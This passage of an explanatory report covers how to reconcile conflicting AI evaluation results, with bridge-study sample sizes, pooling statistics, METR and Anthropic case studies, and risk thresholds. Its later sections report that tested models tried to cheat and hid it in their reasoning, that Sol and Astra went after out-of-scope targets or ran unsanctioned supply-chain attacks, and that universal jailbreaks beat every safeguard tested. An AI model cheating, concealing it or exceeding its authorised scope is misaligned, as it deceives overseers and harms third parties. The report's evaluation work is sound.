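### How many tasks a bridge needs

When the same tasks run under two conditions, each task contributes +1 to the difference if only the first condition passes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if the outcomes match. Let d be the share of tasks whose outcome changes and δ the difference in success rates. The variance for one task is d − δ², so the standard error for n tasks is √((d − δ²)/n). To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80%. Solving for n gives:

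n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

If 20% of tasks change outcome, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes 7.84 × 0.1975 / 0.0025, or about 620 tasks. Two separate sets of tasks with success rates around 70% would need about 1,300 each.

| Difference to detect | 10% of tasks change | 20% change | 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 2,600 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |
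| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 230 |

The evaluators can estimate d from a pilot of about 100 tasks. Part of d is prediction noise, which they can measure with the replications in step 3 and reduce with repeated runs.

Detecting an interaction takes more data because it is a difference between two differences, each measured on its own set of tasks. Detecting an interaction of 5 points takes about 1,240 tasks in each set. With 500 per set, A and B could expect to detect one of about 8 points. Their estimate of −1 point therefore suggests that a large interaction is unlikely, but it doesn't show that the harness effect is the same on both sets.

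### What six memory limits revealed

Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on tasks in a computer terminal, did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic then ran an unusually well-controlled experiment on one condition, computing resources. Its *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to this condition. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's servers treated that amount as a hard limit and stopped any task environment that exceeded it, even briefly, while the leaderboard's servers allowed temporary excesses.

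The engineers ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement (1x) to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks at 1x to 0.5% with no limit, and the success rate rose by 6 points (p < 0.01).

The settings between the strict limit and no limit show that the higher score did not come mostly from preventing crashes. Between 1x and 3x, errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within the noise (p = 0.40), because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Between 3x and no limit, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4. With more memory, the agent could install large software packages and run heavy test suites, so it solved tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out. With only the two end settings, crashes would have looked like the obvious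 explanation, because the strict limit crashed about 5% of the tasks and removing it raised the score by about as much.

A moderate resource allowance therefore corrects the test, but a very generous one changes what it measures. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount and a higher cut-off for each task, close enough together that the score is about the same at both. For Terminal-Bench, a cut-off of three times the recommended amount met this condition.

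The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. The effect varied in size but not direction between Claude models, and Anthropic has not rigorously tested other developers' models. Its evidence about the leaderboard is indirect because the experiment varied the limits on Anthropic's own servers instead of moving the runs to the leaderboard's provider. Memory limits alone are unlikely to explain the 17-point difference between A and B. But if B runs A's harness on its own machines with less memory, several points of the "harness effect" could come from the machines.

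### METR's change of tasks and software

In January 2026 METR changed two things at once. It revised its task suite and moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, which AISI develops. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new set-up. GPT-5's 50% time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. (All these figures predate METR's correction in March.)

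METR also ran some models in the intermediate combinations, which fills in part of a four-cell table for each of those models. The figures are 50% time horizons in minutes, and a dash marks a combination without a published estimate.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
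| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | 320 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | – | – | 214 |

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so ratios are more useful than differences. For o3, moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered the estimate by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. The new tasks raised it by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect. The tasks clearly mattered more than the software, but the size of each effect depends on which version of the other was used. For Opus 4.5, the software change alone lowered the estimate by 7%, so the new tasks must have caused the overall rise. GPT-5 has estimates only for the old tasks in Vivaria and the new tasks in Inspect, so its 55% rise can't be divided between the two changes. METR believes the changes came mainly from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

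As with the March correction, the published intervals don't help compare Vivaria with Inspect, because they mostly reflect the choice of tasks, which was the same in both. METR therefore compared success rates task by task for five models and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. Only three of the 170 tasks differed significantly between the two programs, fewer than chance alone would usually produce.

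No single factor converts an old time horizon into a new one, because the estimates for older models fell and those for recent models rose. These shifts also shortened the doubling time for time horizons since 2023, from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration reflects a change in what the suite measures. Joining old estimates for early models to new estimates for recent ones would therefore mix changes in the models with changes in the suite.

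### Joint testing by national institutes

Government institutes have begun to include bridges in their joint work. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, work in ten languages. Singapore's institute ran all the tests. Japan and Australia then independently repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but a slightly different *inference environment* (the software and hardware that run the model), to see whether the environment affects the results.

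This has the form of a bridge study with one changed condition. The full set had 699 prompts per language, which by the formula above is enough to detect a difference of about 5 points if a fifth of the verdicts change. Grading errors are the main threat to such a comparison. A language model judged each response, and human reviewers disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. The model's errors cancel out if they are equally common in both environments, but a change in the style of the responses could make them more or less common. Human labels for a sample from each environment would reveal this. Singapore also repeated the English tests three times and the Japanese ones twice, and judged the runs consistent enough to use one run per language. Setting a margin for "consistent" in advance would make that judgment easier to check.

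The comparison between languages is harder to interpret because the reviewers changed along with the language. Reassuringly, Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the responses. But a prompt with the same wording can stop measuring what it measured before, as happened with the acid rain question. The Canadian team reviewed the Cantonese responses under Canadian law, under which the copyright on T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* has expired, and this made some prompts about copyright violations invalid.

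### When a full bridge is impossible

Developers retire models, and evaluators can't run new tests on a retired checkpoint. This is one reason METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. The best remedy is to test models before they disappear, as METR did when it ran the new tasks in its old software on an early GPT-4 checkpoint and o1-preview. Once a model is gone, evaluators can still rescore its stored outputs or run the bridge on a similar model that is still available, but the second option assumes that the change affects both models in the same way. METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the new trend line. Those estimates might also have fallen if METR had remeasured the models, since its estimates for both remeasured versions of GPT-4 fell by a third or more.

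Evaluators who want to keep their tasks private can exchange harnesses instead. If A and B each run both harnesses on their own tasks, they fill all four cells without showing each other any tasks. They only need to share pass or fail results under anonymous task numbers. Each site then compares the harnesses on the same tasks and machines, but the task effect includes any difference between A's machines and B's.

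Scores near 100% hide effects that would be large at lower scores. Moving from harness A to harness B on tasks A cut the success rate from 78% to 66%, which reduces the odds of success by about 45%. The same reduction would lower a score of 97% only to about 95%, and a study of 500 tasks would probably miss it. The proper solution is to use harder tasks. Comparing how many steps or tokens successful runs took is easier and may show that one harness makes the work more difficult, but it can't show how many harder tasks the system would fail. Lowering the reasoning effort also brings scores down, but the harness effect may be very different at low effort than at high effort, as it was for GPT-6 Astra.

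A bridge that relies on shared tasks needs many of them. Successive NAEP tests share 70 to 80% of their questions. If A and B had only 20 tasks in common and a fifth of those changed outcome, the difference would have a standard error of about 10 points, making the estimate nearly useless. Systems that both evaluators have already tested can also help, without any new testing. If A and B have each published scores for the same four other models, and B's are 15 to 19 points lower every time, the cause is almost certainly in the evaluators' conditions or tasks. If the scores for the other four agree, the evaluators should check whether they tested the same version of the disputed model.

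The result of a bridge study may hold for one model and not for the next. On METR's old tasks, moving to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's time horizon by about a third and barely changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. An evaluator who had tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have concluded that the two programs were interchangeable. Repeating the full study for every release is too expensive, but running about 100 of the tasks with both harnesses is often affordable. If a fifth of the tasks change outcome, 100 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about 12 points. For harnesses A and B, this check would probably show whether the next model still does much worse with B, but not whether the effect had shrunk from 12.5 points to 8.

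## Why averaging conflicting results can mislead

Many readers would rather average 78% and 61% than spend time and money on a bridge study. Averaging is sound if both results estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent. Suppose a third evaluator, C, follows A's protocol on 500 fresh tasks from the same population and gets 76%. Combining A and C gives 77.0%, with a 95% interval of 74.4% to 79.6%. That interval includes both scores and is narrower than the interval from either result alone. If C had reused A's tasks, chance in the selection of tasks would have affected both scores, and the true uncertainty would be larger than calculated.

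### Pooling 78% and 61%

The usual method is *inverse-variance weighting*, which gives more weight to more precise results:

pooled value = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

SE of the pooled value = 1 / √(Σ wᵢ)

For A and B, this gives 70.9% with a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% interval of 68.1% to 73.6%. That interval lies entirely between A's own interval (74.4% to 81.6%) and B's (56.7% to 65.3%). It is also narrower than either of them, because the standard error depends on the precision of each result but ignores the distance between them. The standard error would be almost the same if A and B had agreed perfectly.

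The buyer who needs 70% would accept the model based on the weighted average of 70.9%. But A and B together recorded 695 passes on 1,000 tasks, and the buyer would reject the model at 69.5%. The two averages differ because the standard error of a success rate shrinks as the rate moves away from 50%, so A's higher score gets 58% of the weight even though both evaluators ran 500 tasks. Adding up the passes avoids this problem for true repeats of one protocol, but neither average is a good basis for the decision in the case of A and B.

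### What the heterogeneity statistics measure

*Heterogeneity* is variation between results beyond what sampling error would produce. Three statistics are in common use. *Cochran's Q* adds up the squared distance of each result from the pooled value, measured in standard errors:

Q = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pooled value)²

A contributes 14.8 to Q and B contributes 20.5, so Q is about 35. If the two results differed only by sampling error, Q would average 1 (the number of results minus one) and would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

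*I-squared* is the share of the variation that comes from heterogeneity and not from chance:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q ≈ 97%

The *Birge ratio*, √(Q / (k − 1)), is about 5.9. If the reported standard errors for A and B were both too small by a factor of 5.9, the gap between the two results would be unremarkable.

With only two results, all three statistics are the z-score from the chance test in another form. The Birge ratio equals z, Q is z squared, and I² is 1 − 1/Q. They become more useful with five or ten results, when no single gap summarises the disagreement.

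I² is easy to misread because it is a proportion, not the size of the gap between results. The same 17-point gap would give an I² of 72% if each evaluation had used 50 tasks. Scores of 78% and 75% from 20,000 tasks each would give an I² of 98%, although few buyers would care about a 3-point difference.

Like any non-significant gap, a low Q doesn't prove agreement. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, warns in its handbook that the test has little power when studies are few or small. A high Q doesn't identify the cause of a disagreement, since it would be 35 whether B's harness dropped old messages, A's grader accepted wrong answers or the tasks differed. Evaluators should therefore decide whether to pool results by comparing the protocols, even when the scores are close.

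### How an average misleads

The average of conflicting results may not describe any setup that was tested. Cochrane notes that when effects really differ across medical trials, the pooled estimate may be an effect that "does not actually exist in any population". In the bridge study, no combination of harness and task set scored within 3 points of the 70.9% average. GPT-6 Astra's two best-known ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, average 81.3%, but neither harness produced that score.

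METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3, 71 and over 270 hours) average about 117 hours, but no rule for scoring cheating gives that figure. Since time horizons grow by multiplication, an analyst could reasonably average their logarithms instead and get about 60 hours. Both averages treat "over 270" as exactly 270. Inverse-variance weighting would be wrong too, because the three estimates come from the same runs, so their errors are not independent. Particle physicists have a similar problem when different analysis techniques give different answers from the same data. The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), the field's standard compilation of measurements, often quotes a range in such cases instead of calculating an average.

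An average also depends on how many evaluators chose each protocol. If three more evaluators copied A's protocol and got 78%, the simple average of the five scores would be 74.6%. If they copied B's and got 61%, it would be 64.4%, and the buyer would make a different decision about the same model. Evaluators often choose a protocol because it is cheap or popular, and neither makes its score more relevant to the buyer. Inverse-variance weighting makes this worse by giving more weight to larger test sets. If A had run 5,000 tasks and B still 500, A would get 93% of the weight and the pooled score would be 76.9%, even if the buyer planned to use B's harness.

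Averaging can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose B has tested a rival model, which scored 66%, but A has not. Under B's conditions, the rival leads the disputed model's 61% by 5 points. If someone replaces that 61% with the average of 69.5%, the rival appears to trail by 3.5 points, because only the disputed model's score includes a result from A's more favourable conditions. The same substitution on ARC-AGI-3 would increase Astra's lead over Sol from 55 points to 74, because Sol's 7.8% comes from the Standard harness alone.

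### Methods that allow for disagreement

Several methods widen the uncertainty when results conflict. Applied to A and B, they give very different intervals.

| Method | Central value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weighting | 70.9% | 68% to 74% |
| The same, with errors scaled up by the Birge ratio | 70.9% | 54% to 87% |
| Random effects, usual interval | 69.5% | 53% to 86% |
| Random effects, interval adjusted for few results | 69.5% | −38% to 178% |
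| Linear pool with equal weights | 69.5% | 57% to 81% |

The second row follows the Particle Data Group, which calls the Birge ratio a scale factor, S. When S is somewhat above 1, the group multiplies the error of its average by S and leaves the average unchanged. It reasons that at least one experiment has probably understated its error, and since nobody knows which, it assumes all the errors are too small by the same factor. For two equally precise results far apart, the enlarged error is about half the distance between them. Combining A and B this way would give 70.9 ± 8.4 points (one standard error).

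This represents the uncertainty better than ± 1.4, but the central value is still a rate that no tested condition produced. The reasoning also fits A and B poorly, because both may have stated their errors correctly and measured different things. The group itself may decline to use the average when Q / (k − 1) is very large, and a value of 35 would probably qualify.

A *random-effects model* assumes that the evaluators' true results differ and are scattered around a common mean with a standard deviation τ. Each evaluator's weight becomes 1 / (SE² + τ²), so a large τ makes the weights nearly equal. Measurement scientists allow for such scatter with good reason, since laboratories commonly differ by more than their stated uncertainties even when they use the same method, as Pintar, Kline and Germer (2026), of NIST, point out. Their paper adopts the term "dark uncertainty" for the excess. Toman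 and Possolo (2009), in *Laboratory Effects Models for Interlaboratory Comparisons*, likewise add the scatter between laboratories to the total uncertainty.

For A and B, the estimated spread τ is about 12 points, but two results are hardly enough to estimate it. The usual interval treats this estimate as exact. The adjusted interval accounts for its uncertainty by multiplying the standard error by 12.71 instead of 1.96, which makes the interval so wide that it extends below 0% and above 100%. With three results, the multiplier is still 4.3. Cochrane considers neither interval fully satisfactory when there are few studies.

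More evaluators would narrow the interval but might not make the mean meaningful. In a talk on combining laboratory results, Amanda Koepke stated the principle that there should be good reason to believe the measured values are roughly centred on the true value. Evaluators don't choose harnesses at random from around some true harness, and most elicitation faults lower scores, so averaging over many harnesses will probably underestimate what a model can do.

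The *linear pool*, one of the methods in NIST's Consensus Builder software (NIST, 2020), keeps the disagreement visible. It treats each result as a probability distribution and mixes the distributions in stated proportions. With equal weights for A and B, half the probability lies around 78% and half around 61%, with less than 1% between 66% and 73%. Reporting only the mean of 69.5% would therefore give readers a very unlikely value.

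NIST says that laboratories in joint measurement exercises very often disagree about how to combine their results. It built another tool, the Decision Tree, to help organisers choose a method. Evaluators would do well to agree on a method before they see the scores, because the choices in the table determine whether the model passes the buyer's 70% threshold.

### Treating the protocol as a variable

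A *hierarchical model* can include the protocol as a possible cause of the differences. In a simple version, each score is the sum of four parts:

score = model's ability + effect of the protocol + adjustment for this model under this protocol + noise

The model estimates how much the protocol matters on average and how much its effect varies between systems. Suppose A and B have both tested the same ten systems, and B's scores average 13 points lower than A's, with the gap having a standard deviation of 3 points across systems. If A then tests a new system and reports 70%, B would probably report about 57%, give or take 7 points. That prediction could save a lot of testing. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the margin would be about 36 points and the prediction would be useless. The variation can be large. In Astra's results, the gap between its two harnesses ranged from 36 to 81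 points depending on reasoning effort.

One pair of scores isn't enough to fit such a model. The difference between 78% and 61% is a single number, so it can't be split into the average effect of the protocol and the adjustment for this particular system. Separating the two requires scores for several systems under both protocols, or the crossed runs of a bridge study.

Stating the results by condition requires no statistical model. The evaluators report 78% on A's tasks with A's harness, 61% on B's tasks with B's harness, and the results for any other combinations they have tested. Each figure is a measured result. But the list grows quickly and doesn't cover untested conditions, so a buyer whose product resembles neither harness still has to guess how the system will perform.

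### How physicists report the neutron lifetime

Physicists have disagreed for years about how long a neutron survives outside an atomic nucleus. In bottle experiments, they trap very slow neutrons and count how many remain after various times. In most beam experiments, they count the protons that decaying neutrons leave behind and compare them with the number of neutrons passing through. CERN Courier's *The beam–bottle debate at PSI* (2026) gives averages of 888.1 ± 2.0 seconds for beams and 877.8 ± 0.3 seconds for magnetic bottles, a difference of about five standard errors.

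The Particle Data Group keeps the two methods apart. Its listing (Navas et al., 2025) averages eight bottle results to get 878.4 ± 0.5 seconds. It also lists the best beam result, 887.7 seconds, but leaves it out of the average. According to a note, including it would give 878.6 ± 0.6 seconds, which is barely different because the bottle results are far more precise as a group. A reader who saw only that combined figure could easily miss that one of the nine results was 9 seconds higher. The main sign of it would be a rise in the scale factor from 1.8 to 2.2.

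The group's summary table gives much less warning. The 2026 edition (Takahashi et al., 2026) lists 878.3 ± 0.4 seconds with a scale factor of 1.8, without the beam value beside it. Someone who copied this entry would learn from the scale factor that the averaged results are not fully consistent, but not that a second method disagrees with all of them.

"Beam" and "bottle" are also rather crude categories. *Neutron Lifetime Discrepancies* (Wietfeldt, 2025) separates bottles with material walls, which average 880.1 seconds, from magnetic bottles, which average 877.8 seconds. These averages differ by four standard errors. At the end of 2024, a group at the Japanese laboratory J-PARC released a beam result of 877.2 seconds, which agrees with the bottle results (*Fundamental Nuclear and Particle Physics At Neutron Sources*, 2025). The result's uncertainty is about 4 seconds, so it is only moderate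 evidence against the older beam value.

J-PARC's method detects electrons instead of protons, so *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) plots bottle experiments, proton-detection beams and electron-detection beams as three separate groups. The paper also infers a neutron lifetime of 873.0 ± 6.3 seconds from the amount of helium formed in the early universe, assuming the standard theory of how it formed. That value agrees with the bottle experiments and the electron-detection beam, and is 2.4 standard errors below the proton-detection beams.

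Evaluators can have the same problem with their own categories. Two harnesses that both count as "standard" may differ in the one setting that matters, so averaging results within a broad label can hide a conflict. If evaluators record the detailed conditions, a later analyst can regroup the results, as the neutron physicists did.

Neutrons presumably have one lifetime, so if the two methods disagree, at least one has an unrecognised error. The main exception would be a rare kind of decay that leaves no proton, because bottle experiments would register the loss and proton counters would miss it. CERN Courier reports that other studies have largely excluded such explanations. The comparison with AI evaluation is limited because a model's success rate depends on the harness, budget and set of tasks, so A and B could disagree permanently and both be right. The case for merging A and B is therefore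 weaker than the case for merging the two neutron methods, which physicists decline to do even though both are meant to measure one constant.

### Composite indices

Epoch AI and CAISI both combine many test results into one score per model. This is easier to defend than averaging 78% and 61%, because they apply one procedure to every model, publish the list of benchmarks and say what the score is for. A single score is also useful to someone who wants to know which of two models is generally stronger, since that is hard to work out from dozens of separate results.

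Epoch AI also has evidence that a single score is meaningful. Across pairs of benchmarks, the median rank correlation is 0.73, so models that do well on one tend to do well on another. The correlation is nearly as high for benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) as for those in the same subject (0.79). However, Epoch AI notes that some benchmarks include models released years apart, and a 2025 model would outscore a 2019 model on almost any test. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence that one score can rank two current models with different strengths.

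When a model has conflicting results on the same benchmark, Epoch AI takes the highest score across settings such as reasoning effort and host instead of averaging, because it wants to capture the upper end of what the model can do. If A's and B's results were two such settings, the index would use 78%. The rule suits that purpose, since a faulty host usually lowers a score. But it favours models tested under many settings, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. When a model has scores on both the old and the corrected version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI counts only the corrected one.

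The index also depends on how Epoch AI handles benchmarks with known errors. It rescales their scores so that the highest achievable score becomes 100%. It estimates that 43% of the problems in the old FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 are faulty, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%. This is reasonable if no model passes a faulty problem, but contaminated models sometimes do.

The mix of benchmarks in an index determines how much each skill counts, even when no one sets explicit weights. Of the 59 benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, only two, ExploitBench and Cybench, are plainly about hacking. CAISI gives cyber tasks a fifth of the weight. Neither choice is an error, but a model that is unusually good or bad at hacking will look different in the two indices. DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap to GPT-5.5 likewise depended heavily on how much weight the held-out tasks received. A composite index is useful when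 its weights match what the user wants to measure, so users have to check whether they do.

### When a decision needs one number

The best argument for averaging is practical. A buyer signs one contract, and a regulator applies one threshold. Often, though, the decision doesn't need a combined figure. If the buyer required only 55%, both results would pass. When the results fall on either side of the threshold, as they do at 70%, a weighted average is defensible if the weights represent something the buyer can state. One possibility is expected use. Suppose 70% of the buyer's work will resemble A's conditions and 30% will resemble B's:

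0.7 × 78% + 0.3 × 61% = 72.9%

This is the success rate the buyer should expect across all the work, assuming each score carries over. It reaches 70% when A's conditions make up about 53% of the work, so to decide, the buyer only needs to know whether the share is above or below that. Inverse-variance weights can't provide this because they reflect the precision of each score, not the buyer's work.

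The weights can also be probabilities. If the buyer doesn't yet know which harness the finished product will resemble, they might think there is a 60% chance that A's record applies and a 40% chance that B's does. The expected success rate is then 71.2%. That average is enough if every extra success is worth the same amount. If the buyer needs at least 70%, the average is misleading, because the product will succeed at either about 78% or about 61% of tasks. The only number the buyer needs then is the 40% chance of falling short.

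For dangerous abilities, the average can hide the result that matters most. Suppose the 500 tasks were cyberattacks and a government had decided to restrict any model that could complete 75% of them. The average of 69.5% is below the limit, but if A's successes are genuine, the model can exceed the limit with the right harness.

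## Reporting and deciding while the results still disagree

Some conflicts stay unresolved. The developer may retire the model before anyone can run a bridge study, or the study's interval may be too wide to separate the possible causes. Decisions often can't wait for a better study. A co-author of an eight-week biology trial, writing for METR (2026), points out that four new frontier models came out during the trial. People who have to decide in the meantime can still learn a good deal from conflicting results if they weigh successes and failures differently.

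### What one success shows

One genuine success shows that a system can do a task under those conditions. Failures elsewhere don't disprove this, because weak elicitation may have caused them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that two weeks spent improving one model's elicitation, through its prompts, tools and agent design, raised its success rate on AISI's cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up needed only about 13% as many tokens as the unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate.

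How far a failure should lower an estimate depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability. Let P be the probability, before the test, that a model has some ability, and r the chance that the test would reveal it if so:

P(ability, given a failure) = P(1 − r) / (P(1 − r) + 1 − P)

Suppose P is 50%. A failure on a hurried test with r = 0.3 lowers the probability only to 41%, while a failure on a thorough test with r = 0.9 lowers it to 9%. One verified success on either test would raise it close to 100%.

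The same reasoning applies to A and B if they used the same 500 tasks. In the paired comparison, A recorded 390 passes, and B passed 17 tasks that A recorded as failures. If all these passes are genuine, the system can do at least 407 of the tasks, or 81%, which is more than either evaluator reported. A customer shouldn't expect 81% in practice, since neither set-up achieved it.

### When failures count for more

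Contamination or cheating can make a success misleading. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often left it out of their written reasoning. Someone therefore has to read the whole transcript of a surprising success, and ideally the system should also succeed on a new task of the same kind.

How much a rare success matters depends on the use. If a model completes an attack in 1% of independent attempts, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. That is alarming if attempts are easy to repeat and nobody notices the failures. But a 1% success rate is useless to a company that wants to automate its accounts.

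For claims about reliability or safety, failures are stronger evidence than successes. One verified failure disproves the claim that a safeguard always works, but even if a safeguard blocks 300 independent attacks out of 300, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. The *rule of three* puts the upper limit at roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. AISI found a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that gets past safeguards across a range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested by the time of its trends report. The safeguards still differed in how much effort an attacker needed. AISI's experts took 10 minutes to break one model's protection against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break that of another model released six months later.

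### Choosing the record that fits the decision

When two results are both sound, the decision often settles which one to use.

| Question to decide | Result to rely on | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model be dangerous in skilled hands? | Best-effort elicitation, with the developer's filters off | Treating a low score from a plain harness as proof of safety |
| What can ordinary users get from it today? | The deployed configuration, with safeguards on | Quoting a score that no customer could reproduce |
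| Which of several models is stronger? | A shared harness, with the same tasks and budget | Comparing one model's best set-up with another's plain one |
| Will the safeguards hold? | Skilled attacks on the deployed configuration | Counting refusals of simple, undisguised requests |

AISI follows the first row when it gives models open internet access and switches off the developers' cyber classifiers to find out what a capable attacker could do. It says these conditions do not reflect how the public accesses the models.

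Sometimes nobody has produced the result a decision needs. Whoever is deciding then has to use the closest available result and note which way it probably errs. For example, a government that has only a plain-harness score should treat it as a minimum for what the system can do, while a company that has only a best-effort score should expect its own product to do worse.

### How sure to be before acting

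Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit whether or not they turn out to be needed, and a dangerous ability without safeguards costs 20. If p is the probability that the model has the ability, leaving it unguarded has an expected cost of 20p. Safeguards are worth their price when

20p > 1, or p > 5%

This assumes that the safeguards prevent the whole loss. If they prevent only half of it, the threshold doubles to 10%.

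Two people can disagree about the evidence and still agree about what to do. Suppose A reports several successful attacks, and an analyst who trusts A's record thinks there is a 60% chance that they are genuine. Another analyst trusts B, whose thorough test found nothing, and thinks there is a 9% chance that the system has the ability. If the threshold for installing safeguards is 5%, both analysts would install them. If the safeguards were half as effective and the threshold were therefore 10%, only the first analyst would install them, and finding out who is right would become urgent.

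Resolving the conflict is useful even when the action is already clear, because it might show that the safeguards are unnecessary. For the second analyst, a perfect test would have a 91% chance of showing this and saving the whole unit, so it would be worth up to 0.91 units. A regulator can install safeguards now and also pay for the test.

The decision should also depend on whether anyone can reverse it. The post for METR argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable for a closed-weight model if misuse is unlikely, because the developer can tighten its safeguards later. The argument fails for releases that nobody can take back, such as published weights. The same probability of danger therefore justifies more caution before an open-weight release.

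### METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because its estimates ran from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how it scored cheating. It instead judged the risk from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR therefore did not believe that Sol would make fully automated AI research possible, or that it met the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which links levels of dangerous ability to required safeguards.

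This was reasonable because METR didn't need to know whether Sol's time horizon was 11 or 71 hours to judge whether it could replace a research staff. But the other evidence has weaknesses too. The benchmark scores came from the company whose model METR was evaluating, and a long-term trend can't show whether one model has jumped ahead of it. METR also concluded that Sol lacks an ability, which is the kind of claim that tests support least well. The conclusion deserves moderate confidence, and METR worded it as a belief.

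### OpenAI's precautions with Astra

OpenAI had to decide how to treat GPT-6 Astra before it had finished testing the model. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

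OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every agentic use of the model, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the company's evidence as preliminary.

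The designation came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried about contamination and built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra also did much better than Sol on these, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Training data can't easily explain successes that depend on flaws nobody had known about. The published exploit-writing scores come from a special access programme for cyber defenders, so they are evidence of Astra's ability but little evidence of what ordinary users can obtain.

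OpenAI had thus acted 25 days before it was convinced, which is the right choice under the threshold calculation when the possible loss is large. If the later tests had gone the other way, it would have lost a few weeks on part of one project. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also slow or stop users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

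However, "cannot rule out" is a vague standard because it specifies no probability. A developer could apply it to almost any strong model, or avoid applying it when a launch is near. OpenAI wrote the framework, judged that Astra had crossed the threshold, and judged its own safeguards sufficient for release. In August it promised that government agencies and safety organisations would test the model, but the September post contains no results from government testers.

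A second conflict over Astra concerns whether it stays within its authorised scope. OpenAI reported that Astra was far more likely to do so than Sol. In tests with tempting targets outside the assigned task, Sol went after them 56% of the time and Astra never did. Later that month, AISI reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on the software that other people's systems depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be accurate, because the two tests used different temptations. But for the safety claim that Astra reliably stays within its limits, the failures AISI observed outweigh the clean runs OpenAI reported.

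### Whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology

Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps beginners do biology that someone could misuse, and got very different results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people questions and problems to solve on a computer, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. In both studies, the comparison group had the internet but no AI.

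| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 10 novices without a technical background and 47 with one |
| Work | Hands-on laboratory tasks | Eight sets of digital tasks |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Main outcome | Completing all three core tasks | Accuracy |
| Without AI | 6.6% (5 of 76) | About 5% |
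| With AI | 5.2% (4 of 77) | Over 17% |
| Published ratio, with 95% interval | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

The two ratios aren't directly comparable. Hong and colleagues divided one success rate by the other, while Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 is an odds ratio. They describe it as "4.16× more accurate", but accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. AISI reports an odds ratio of 4.7 for non-experts writing a workable laboratory plan but gives few details, so Zhang and colleagues' study is the stronger evidence of a large gain on text-based tasks.

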